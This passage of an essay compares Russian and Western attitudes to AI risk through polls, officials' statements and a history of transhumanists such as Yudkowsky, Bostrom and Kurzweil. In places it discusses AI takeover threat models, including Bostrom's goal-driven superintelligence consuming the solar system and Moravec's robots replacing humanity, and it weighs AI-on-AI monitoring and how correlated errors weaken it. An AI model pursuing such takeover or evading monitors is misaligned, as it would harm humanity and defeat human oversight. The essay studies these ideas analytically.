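| Answer | Russia, May 2026 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks for society are very high | 15% | 25% |
| Risks are high or very high | 52% | 57% |
| Benefits are high or very high | 41% | 25% |
| More concerned than excited | 25% | 50% |
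| Equally concerned and excited | 47% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned | 21% | 10% |
| AI should have a big role in finding financial crimes | 61% | 35% |
| AI should have no role in governing the country | 59% | 60% |
| AI should have no role in advising people about faith | 73% | 73% |

Russians are clearly more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are, but not much less aware of its dangers. More Russians see high risks than see high benefits, and they are as unwilling as Americans to let AI govern.

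The samples differ in ways that probably make Russians look a little calmer than they are. According to the news agency Prime (2026), VCIOM questioned 1,600 adults through its online panel, while Pew questioned 5,023. VCIOM's panel covers only internet users, whereas Pew's sample represents all adults. Russians who stay offline tend to be older and may well be warier. Smak, Karpova and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Monitoring*, put VCIOM's sampling error at up to 3.1 percentage points. Combined with Pew's 1.6 points, that gives a margin of about 3.5 points for differences between the countries, so the five-point gap in "high or very high" is only just outside it.

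The surveys are also 11 months apart. In September 2026 a CNN poll found that three quarters of Americans felt more fear and concern than hope about AI, RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Pew had let people say that they felt both equally, and 83% of those who leaned one way were more concerned, so the CNN result need not mean that Americans had become more afraid since then.

Smak and colleagues warn that question wording and the circumstances of fieldwork can also bias results. In Russia those circumstances include a war and, since 2022, the risk of prosecution for criticising the army. Some people avoid pollsters or give answers that sound safe. AI is not a forbidden subject, so the effect should be much smaller than for a question about the fighting. But the president promotes AI and the state owns the pollster, so a cautious person might guess that enthusiasm is the approved answer. The published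 percentages do not show how many respondents did so.

America is also unusually worried about AI, which affects any comparison with Russia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that majorities in most countries think the benefits of AI outweigh its drawbacks, with more scepticism in North America and Europe. Russian enthusiasm may therefore be fairly ordinary and need no specifically Russian explanation.

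### Afraid of what?

Someone who rates the risks of AI as high may be thinking of an everyday problem such as its use in homework. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center asked part of its sample to give the main reason for their rating in their own words. Among those who saw high risks, 27% feared that people would lose abilities or connections with one another, and 18% worried about false information. Another 17% mentioned human control of AI, including 9% who feared AI "taking over". Concerns about control also varied, and the report illustrates them with a man who thought that society would regulate AI too slowly.

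About 5% of American adults (9% of 57%) gave an AI takeover as their main reason for seeing high risks. If Russians who see high risks had the same reasons in the same proportions, the Russian figure would be 4.7%. A poll of this size could not detect the difference. The "very high" figures, 15% against 25%, are therefore very weak evidence of whether Russians worry less about AI risk.

Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023) reports an older Russian poll that did record people's reasons. The Public Opinion Foundation (FOM) questioned 1,500 adults in 53 regions on 14–16 April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. It found that 33% expected the rapid spread of neural networks to harm humanity, 29% expected it to do good, 14% expected both and 24% were undecided. The harms people named were mental decline, unemployment, dependence on machines,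 and technical failures that could kill. A machine could cause all of these without having any goal of its own, so they are not the AI risk that the headline suggests.

FOM's results by age don't fit well with the idea that Soviet technocratic optimism kept Russians calm. Among people over 60, who had grown up and usually started work in the Soviet Union, 40% expected harm. Among those aged 18 to 30, 52% expected benefit. If a Soviet education taught people to trust machines, the older group should have been calmer. Older people may be warier of new technology everywhere, which could hide a Soviet effect, but these figures show no sign of one.

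The poll closest to the subject of AI risk is a 2025 VCIOM survey about robots. www1.ru reports that 33% feared robots getting out of control. More people feared the degradation of human labour (41%), hacking (38%) and breakdowns that would stop important processes (35%), while 24% feared unpredictable decisions by machines.

The Russian figure of a third is not comparable with the American figure of one in twenty. The Russian answers add up to about 200%, so people could give several, and they probably chose from a list, which would remind them of dangers they would not have thought of themselves. "Out of control" could also mean a faulty machine in a factory. Still, the idea of a runaway machine is probably not foreign to Russians, since many accept it as a danger when somebody mentions it.

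### Reasons for calm

Most Russians do not expect today's AI to be moral. In VCIOM's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 6% thought it could already make decisions according to ethical norms, and a third thought it never would. Two thirds wanted people to use it only in some areas of life, the same share as in 2023. The public seems to share little of the cosmist faith that reason and goodness grow together, at least when it comes to the AI it knows.

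People who doubt that an intelligent machine will be good accept part of the argument for AI risk, but they can still be calm if they think the machine will never act by itself. Oleg Mavrin, a VCIOM expert, expressed a similar view in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *No morals* (2026). He called AI a powerful tool, not an independent arbiter, because it has no inner standard of truth and cannot take responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. Soviet cyberneticians might have written the same. Mavrin used this argument to explain why people have to check what AI produces, which is good advice as long as they are able to check it.

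Other Russians may doubt that machines can surpass them. Valery Fedorov, VCIOM's director, said in November 2026 that Russians, unlike people in Western countries, were sure that no AI could replace them at work, according to RIA Novosti's *Russians are sure AI will not replace them at work* (2026). The transhumanists looked forward to artificial brains, so this belief could not have reassured them. If Fedorov is right about the public, ordinary Russians and transhumanists were calm for opposite reasons, and one group's attitude can't explain the other's.

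Most Russians do not share Soviet planners' hopes for computers either. VCIOM asked 1,600 adults by telephone on 4 October 2024 how far they trusted AI in different fields. According to TASS's *To trust or not to trust* (2024), 44% had high trust in virtual assistants such as smart speakers. Only 19% trusted AI in the economy and 13% in public administration, the two fields where Soviet cyberneticians most wanted to use computers. Eight percent of respondents saw good effects in all three areas that VCIOM asked about, and another 8% saw bad effects in all three.

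Conservative and religious critics in Russia are openly alarmed about dehumanisation and foreign influence, rather than AI risk. Someone who fears dehumanisation, as Patriarch Kirill does, might want to ban even a perfectly obedient machine. Nationalists who fear foreign influence, such as the Izborsky Club, might want to build a dangerous machine if Russians owned it. Neither fear would lead anyone to study how to give a machine the right goals, though both could win support for strict rules.

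### Putin's instrument

Vladimir Putin raised the threats from AI at a meeting with students and young scientists in Novosibirsk in August 2026. When a student told him he had nothing to fear, Putin replied with a smile that he had never been afraid of anything. The headline of RT's *Putin said he is not afraid of threats from AI technologies* (2026) is based on this reply, which was a joke about his courage and expressed no view of AI.

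He was more serious on 26 November, at Sberbank's annual AI conference. He said that as AI grew more autonomous and AI agents appeared, it could become an "even more powerful instrument in human hands", for creation or harm, including military harm. The headline of RIA Novosti's report (2026) replaced "instrument" (*orudie*) with "weapon" (*oruzhie*), which made him sound more alarmed than he was.

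Putin acknowledged that machines are becoming more autonomous, which could put them beyond human control, but he still treated them as remaining under human control. He did not explain why autonomous agents would remain instruments. At the same conference, he described a threat from abroad in more detail. He said Russia must avoid a situation in which others "press a button" and everything stops working, according to Lenta.ru's *Putin warned of risks connected with artificial intelligence* (2026). He proposed that Russia develop its own foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products run.

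Replacing foreign AI systems with Russian ones would protect Russia from a foreign company cutting off its service, but not from a Russian model with the wrong goals. A country that hurries to replace foreign systems may also have less time to test its own.

### Medvedev's mercy of the victor

Dmitry Medvedev, the former president to whom the transhumanist Danila Medvedev addressed his open letter in 2010, is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. He published a post on AI on 14 September 2026, just after several AI researchers left American laboratories in protest at what they considered reckless management. RT's *"The threat is more than real"* (2026) quotes the post at length.

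Medvedev accused the creators of AI of being disingenuous. In his view, they feared lawsuits rather than AI destroying humanity, since that prospect was "quite vague". An AI that runs a factory or a transport hub might make aircraft collide or wreck a nuclear power station, and the victims would sue its makers for billions.

Yet he also said that the fear of people coming to regret creating an AI that had escaped their control was real. He thought countries ought to agree on principles for AI, but that corporate greed would prevent it, leaving people to count on the "mercy of the victor". Nobody knew what a superintelligence would be like, he said, and it might take pity on its parents.

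The two halves fit together badly, though they are consistent if "vague" means distant or hard to picture rather than impossible. Medvedev often posts to provoke, so it is hard to know how much of this he meant. But if he meant the second half literally, he accepted nearly the whole argument for AI risk. A victor must be stronger than the people it defeats, and asking it for mercy assumes that it can decide how to treat them, which an instrument cannot do.

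Medvedev rejected the premise that someone can usefully act now. Alexey Turchin at least wrote to the future AI, giving it reasons to behave well. Medvedev offered no reasons and no plan, although he holds an office from which he could have proposed one. People may stay silent or do nothing because they think the danger can't be averted, so silence or inaction does not prove that they think AI is safe.

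### Machines to watch machines

Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, made the most practical proposal two weeks later. (He is not the Krasnikov who compared cosmism with transhumanism.) He told Sputnik Serbia (2026) that people would find it harder and harder to control AI, so developers should build models in which one AI controls another, and perhaps a third. He also wanted rules for AI development, a careful search for weaknesses in the frameworks that language models are built on, and a preference for Russian companies' products.

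Supervision by AI could help a great deal if the supervisors make different mistakes. Suppose each of two supervisors misses one dangerous action in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they learned from the same data and the second misses half of what the first missed, both will miss one in twenty. The main difficulty is that the supervisors also need the right goals and enough capability to understand what they are watching, and people who cannot check the original AI may be unable to check its supervisors.

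Krasnikov nevertheless assumed that people may lose control of artificial intelligence, a possibility the Soviet tradition had usually denied. As head of the Academy, he was asking how to control it forty years after Germogen Pospelov denied that it could exist. Sputnik's report on his proposal also cited two Anthropic employees who put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%.

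## Comparison with transhumanists elsewhere

Russians are only slightly less worried about AI than Americans, so public opinion can't explain much of Russian transhumanists' lack of concern. These transhumanists may also have been less unusual than they seem. If most transhumanists elsewhere ignored AI risk too, then the few in the United States and Britain who worried about it are the exception to explain.

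### The Extropians

In the 1990s the best-known transhumanists in the English-speaking world were the Extropians. Their leader, Max More, was an Englishman who had moved to America and changed his name from Max O'Connor. The Observer (1995) described their greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), their special handshake and their private vocabulary, which included "cryocrastination", meaning putting off arrangements for cryonics.

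Optimism was one of the Extropians' official principles. *The Extropian Principles* called it "dynamic optimism" in its 1996 text and "practical optimism" in its 1998 text (More, 1998). More wrote that big innovations excited Extropians rather than frightening them, though he also favoured developing powerful technologies carefully. He listed fifteen technologies, including AI, that he said would change lives for the better, and he did not mention in that passage that any of them might go wrong. He expected people to evolve with their machines and finally to build the machines into themselves.

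Most of this, except the politics, would have fitted easily into the programme of Russia 2045. Max More rejected what he called the technocratic idea of central control by "self-proclaimed experts", and he wanted many small experiments instead of one plan. Soviet cyberneticians trusted planners to direct machines and the Extropians trusted free individuals to do so, but neither group saw the machines themselves as much of a threat.

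### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky began as a bolder optimist than More and wanted superintelligence of any kind, as soon as possible. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" at 17 and sent "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians' mailing list on 1 January 2000. That July he founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By its own account, the institute's first goal was to speed up progress towards machines smarter than people.

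In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky later explained why he had seen no danger in superintelligence. He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but thought that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He traced this confidence to a childhood love of technology and did not mention Fedorov. In Moscow, David Dubrovsky was similarly confident about minds without bodies. Yudkowsky, who founded the first organisation on AI risk, therefore started from a belief that looks cosmist in a Russian author.

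Yudkowsky's doubts grew slowly. At first he thought about an AI's goals only as a precaution, in case his theory of morality was wrong. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to design a benevolent AI and how its psychology might differ from a person's. Even then he meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He dates the final break to late 2002, when he admitted to himself that he did not know how to build such a machine safely and had to stop.

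By his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), the decisive idea came from a science-fiction story that he never finished. The story involved a physical device that forced certain outcomes to happen. Comparing it with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. The kind he had in mind contains a model linking actions to outcomes, and a "utility function" that scores the outcomes. In the standard mathematical form, it chooses the action with the highest value of

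Σ *P*(outcome | action) × *U*(outcome)

where *P* is the probability of an outcome if the machine takes that action, *U* is the score, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Learning more about the world improves *P*. It does nothing to *U*, so the machine gets better at reaching its goal whether or not the goal is a good one. When Yudkowsky looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

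A reader using the name Roko objected that minds need not work like this and that his own did not. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not such tidy optimizers. The formula therefore refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees goodness by showing that a very capable machine could have terrible goals, but it doesn't show how likely such goals are.

Yudkowsky wrote both essays six years after the events and warned that he was unsure what order they happened in, or even in which years. Another reader remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. The dated text of June 2001 supports part of this account, because he already considered benevolence something engineers had to design. MIRI's tax filings also give its purpose in 2000–2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so for a time he evidently wanted to be both fast and safe.

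Very little of this depended on where he lived. He had no patron who told him to worry and no established field to join. But he did have a mailing list full of people who read his designs closely and pointed out their flaws. A Russian his age would have had a harder time finding such readers.

### How few people it took

Nick Bostrom, also an Extropian, was working on the same problem. He presented an early version of his paper on existential risk in Palo Alto in April 2001, the same month Yudkowsky released a draft of his text on friendly AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) cites that draft and thanks Brian Atkins for comments. The field's two founding documents thus came from people who were reading each other's drafts.

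Bostrom ranked the ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that people live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. In his example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He still wanted superintelligence to be developed early because it could help with the other dangers. He complained that hardly anyone had studied these dangers, and wrote that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly.

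*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis by Jan Leike, an AI researcher who later led safety work at OpenAI, gives a short history of the concern. It names the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who warned about the singularity in 1993, followed by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and it treats Bostrom as the more important of the two in bringing the subject to the mainstream. Others, including Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and the computer scientist Bill Joy, had also written warnings. The idea would probably have survived without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but it had been in print since 1960 without anyone founding an institute to work on it.

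Luck also played a part. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute, enough for a few people for three years. According to a story told at the institute, Bostrom had been seated next to Martin at a dinner for donors.

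Even then, AI was not the institute's main subject. In its early years, the institute mostly studied the ethics of human enhancement, and Anders Sandberg worked on uploading. Bostrom began a book on catastrophic risks in general, and one chapter grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). For several years the Oxford institute's priorities looked fairly similar to those of Russian transhumanists, but its researchers were also paid to think about what could go wrong.

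Funding for work on AI risk was modest for a long time. Peter Thiel, who also paid for research on ageing, offered to match $100,000 in donations to the Singularity Institute. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from it. In the winter of 2010–11, Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match $125,000. Larger sums came later. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records Elon Musk's $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that MIRI had received over $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy alone by July 2022.

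Dmitry Itskov spent about $3 million in little more than two years, thirty times what Thiel offered to match. Russia therefore had enough money at one point to pay for an organization the size of the early Singularity Institute. It lacked a person who wanted to spend ten years on AI risk and a donor who wanted to fund that work.

Only a few people were at the centre: Yudkowsky, the two Atkinses, Bostrom, Sandberg and a handful of donors. With so few people, chance alone can make two countries look very different. Suppose one active transhumanist in 1,000 would found an organisation on AI risk. A movement with 1,000 active members would have a 63% chance of including such a person, and a movement with 100 would have a 10% chance. The rate is invented, but if the Russian movement had about 100 active members, probably nobody in it would have done what Yudkowsky did.

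### Cases that change one thing

Individual transhumanists elsewhere help separate the proposed causes of Russian calm about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who was born in Austria and worked in America, hoped to move human minds into machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he also expected robots with minds of their own to surpass people and take over from them. He did not mind, because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. He therefore saw machines both as bodies for human minds and as separate agents, and his reason for being calm about the separate agents had nothing to do with uploading.

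Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example of a transhumanist who was calm about AI because he saw machines as future human bodies. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he admitted that no technical measure could give complete protection against a hostile superintelligence. But he expected AI to enter people's bodies and brains, and thought it would share human values because it would be human. He predicted the singularity for 2045, the year Itskov later put in his movement's name. Kurzweil later co-founded Singularity University, a kind of business school for people who want to use fast-growing technologies. In 2012 the university bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, from Yudkowsky's institute, which then focused more on mathematics.

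Ben Goertzel is a cosmist outside Russia. He was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, mainly to lead OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general intelligence. He stepped down after the institute lost interest in OpenCog. That year he published *A Cosmist Manifesto* and an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "scary idea", that an AI without a proven design for friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. He thought researchers would learn more about safety by building early systems. His view would fit the explanation that cosmism made people less worried about AI risk, but he was also an engineer whose project depended on continuing to build AI, which could also explain it.

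Hugo de Garis, an Australian who tried to build artificial brains, also used the word "Cosmist", but he was far more concerned about AI risk than post-Soviet transhumanists generally were. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Cosmists are people who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans are people who want to stop them. He predicted that their quarrel would lead to a war that would kill billions, and he thought the machines might exterminate humanity if the Cosmists won. He leaned towards the Cosmists anyway, which shows that a person can fully accept AI risk and still want to build the machines. He seems to have taken the name from the cosmos rather than from Fedorov, so his case is weak evidence about Russian cosmism.

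Jaan Tallinn is the closest thing to a test case for the Soviet explanation. He was born in Soviet Estonia in 1972 and was 19 when the country regained its independence. After reading Yudkowsky's essays, he became one of the main donors to work on AI risk. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. His Soviet childhood didn't prevent him from worrying about AI, but Estonians had their own reasons to distrust planners in Moscow, and by the time he read Yudkowsky he had spent years in an international software business that worked in English.

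France has an organised transhumanist movement but no Soviet past or cosmist tradition. The French Transhumanist Association, also known as Technoprog, dates from about 2010 and focuses on longer lives and fair access to technology. At a Paris conference in 2014, its members and foreign colleagues adopted a declaration that includes a call to join movements working against existential risk, but they did not found an institute to do this work. France got a centre for AI safety ten years later, from circles close to effective altruism. Russia followed much the same pattern. The movement's mission statement included a sentence about danger, but practical interest grew among readers of LessWrong.

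| Case | Machines as future bodies | Cosmist ideas | Soviet background | Distant from English debate | Patron who wanted immortality | Dedicated organiser with steady money | Response to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian movement, 2003–2013 | Yes | Some | Some | Partly | Yes | No | One serious writer, no organisation |
| Extropians, 1990s | Yes | Little | No | No | No | No | Little concern |
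| Singularity Institute, after 2002 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Central purpose |
| Bostrom's Oxford institute | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | One subject at first, later the main one |
| Moravec | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Expected machines to take over, and approved |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Little | No | No | No | No | Admitted the danger, stayed optimistic |
| Goertzel | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Thought the fear exaggerated |
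| De Garis | Partly | In name | No | No | No | No | Expected catastrophe, built anyway |
| Tallinn | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, as donor | Co-founded a centre |
| French movement | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | A sentence in a declaration |

None of the first five factors is necessary for people to be calm about AI. The Extropians were calm about it without cosmism, a Soviet past, a language barrier or a patron like Itskov. Soviet cyberneticians who denied that machines could think were also calm, though they did not hope to live in a machine.

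Most of the factors were also not enough on their own to prevent concern about AI risk. Bostrom hoped for uploading, Thiel wanted to live longer, Tallinn grew up in the Soviet Union, and Alexey Turchin followed Fedorov, yet all four took AI risk seriously. Distance from the English-language debate is harder to judge, because people usually can't worry about an argument they have never encountered. But Yudkowsky had hardly any debate to join in 2000, so people can evidently work out the danger for themselves.

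A factor can fail both tests and still matter. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but doctors know it causes lung cancer because they have compared huge numbers of people. The table has only ten rows, while six factors that are either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no case. Only the Russian row combines all of the first five factors, so if those factors matter only together, these cases could not show it.

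The sixth factor, "no organiser", fits the table best, but partly because an organisation on AI risk needs someone to organise and fund it, so saying that Russia had no organiser is close to saying that it had no organisation. The factor also does not explain what people believed about AI risk, since de Garis expected a catastrophe without any such backing.

The three organised cases are not independent either. Yudkowsky and Bostrom influenced each other, and Tallinn learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky, so they are closer to one case that spread than to three separate ones. On this evidence, Russia was typical. Transhumanist movements usually expected advanced AI but did little about its dangers, and the exception was one small network of English speakers.

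It is still somewhat puzzling that Russian transhumanists showed little concern about AI risk, since they could have taken it up from Turchin instead of having to invent it as Yudkowsky did.

### What a worried person has to believe

Four beliefs made concern about AI risk easier to take up. The first is that a machine can have goals of its own. Yudkowsky's optimizer illustrates this, because its goal is a separate part that an engineer could set to anything. Russians who pictured a person inside every machine found little use for this idea. The belief isn't enough by itself, because one also has to care whether the goals that win are human ones. Moravec held the belief but, like Valentin Turchin and Tsiolkovsky, was content for something better than present-day people to inherit the world.

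A second belief is that progress can fail permanently. Yudkowsky thought this was the hardest to learn. He wrote that he had admitted for some time that AI could go wrong without feeling that it could really happen, like a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He also noticed that other AI researchers feared being overtaken by rivals much more vividly than they feared killing everyone. Turchin, who catalogued solar flares and nuclear accidents, plainly had no trouble imagining failure. Itskov's timetable gave a date for every success but did not include a plan for what to do if something failed.

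Giving great weight to future generations makes concern about AI risk more likely, but it isn't required, because the people alive now are reason enough to object to extinction. In a footnote relevant to immortalists, Bostrom wrote that if a good future has to include the people who are alive today, then the current death rate of 150,000 a day is itself part of a disaster that may be existential, which is a reason to hurry.

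Finally, a person has to think that a small group can make a difference. The Extropians prized personal responsibility, and Bostrom argued that a million dollars would do little for world peace but could change research on existential risk a great deal. But Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, told Yudkowsky in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that his group was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Legg thought somebody less careful would get there first, and that Yudkowsky's work would then probably not affect the future at all.

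Legg was right that careful developers are likely to lose a race. If building an AI takes ten years and building a safe one takes fifteen, the safe one arrives five years after the other. Safety work would matter only if the leaders adopted its results or agreed to wait. Both have happened to a limited extent, since the leading companies now employ people to work on safety. But MIRI says its own efforts failed to prevent the present emergency, and it now wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.

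Russian transhumanists believed that small groups could shape the future. A group of about a hundred set out to abolish death and wrote to the UN about it. Their plans suggest that they believed less strongly that a machine's goals may differ from people's and that the future can go permanently wrong.

### Is the concern itself an ideology?

Some critics would call this comparison misdirected, because they see the worried Westerners as the ones with a strange ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the wish to bring about the singularity), modern cosmism, rationalism in the style of LessWrong, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat these as one bundle with roots in 20th-century eugenics.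 They argue that its followers use visions of utopia and extinction to justify building unsafe AI, while neglecting people whom present systems already harm.

The TESCREAL bundle describes a real network. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Goertzel knew one another, and each belonged to several of its parts. But the bundle can't explain why some of its members worried about AI and others didn't, because Gebru and Torres include both people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to kill everyone. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both fit, and Yudkowsky fit in 1999 as well as in 2003, so membership explains neither why the two men differed nor why Yudkowsky's view changed.

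The order of events is another difficulty for the thesis. Yudkowsky was writing about friendly AI by 2001, years before he started LessWrong and before effective altruism or longtermism had a name. He wrote his essays on rationality partly to recruit people who could work on the problem. So for three of the bundle's seven parts, the concern came first and helped create the ideology. Wiener, who was outside the bundle, warned in 1960 about machines with the wrong purpose. The philosopher Seth Lazar has similarly complained that the thesis is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. The inclusion of cosmism has also met with some amusement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist in his life.

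Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a broader attack on speculation about AI. He traces it to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of technology companies, and thinks that researchers who study existential risk favor imagined dangers over well-documented ones. He points out that Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential disaster, even if people go on living. This criticism is fair, since someone who isn't a transhumanist might think a modest, comfortable human future was a good result. But it affects only one part of Bostrom's definition, and people can object to extinction without holding any particular philosophy.

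A hostile New Statesman review (2025) of Yudkowsky's latest book puts him in the tradition of people who preach the end of the world. It also quotes Thiel, his early funder, as saying that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist", so opponents of slowing AI down evidently use religious language too.

Even if the critics are right about where the concern came from, an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Yudkowsky's optimizer came from an unfinished science-fiction story, but the argument about *P* and *U* is as good or bad as it would have been in a textbook. Origins do affect how much weight to give the number of believers. If a hundred people fear AI because they all read the same blog, their agreement is little more evidence than the blog alone.

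So the critics' objections to the argument itself deserve more attention than their account of where it came from. Grba's most direct objection is that there is no reason to think software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But the fear does not depend on that assumption. The only goal of the machine in Bostrom's example is to solve a mathematical problem, and it takes over the solar system because it can use the matter. Grba comes close to granting this when he describes the worry as one about crude pursuit of a goal rather than a will to power. He also doubts that computers can match human intelligence, but that position has become much harder to hold as AI systems have improved.

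The same standard applies to Russian transhumanists. Even if someone proved that they were calm about AI because they had read Fedorov, or because Itskov was paying, they could still have been right. Such proof would not make Dubrovsky's prediction about the values of a bodiless mind any better or worse supported.
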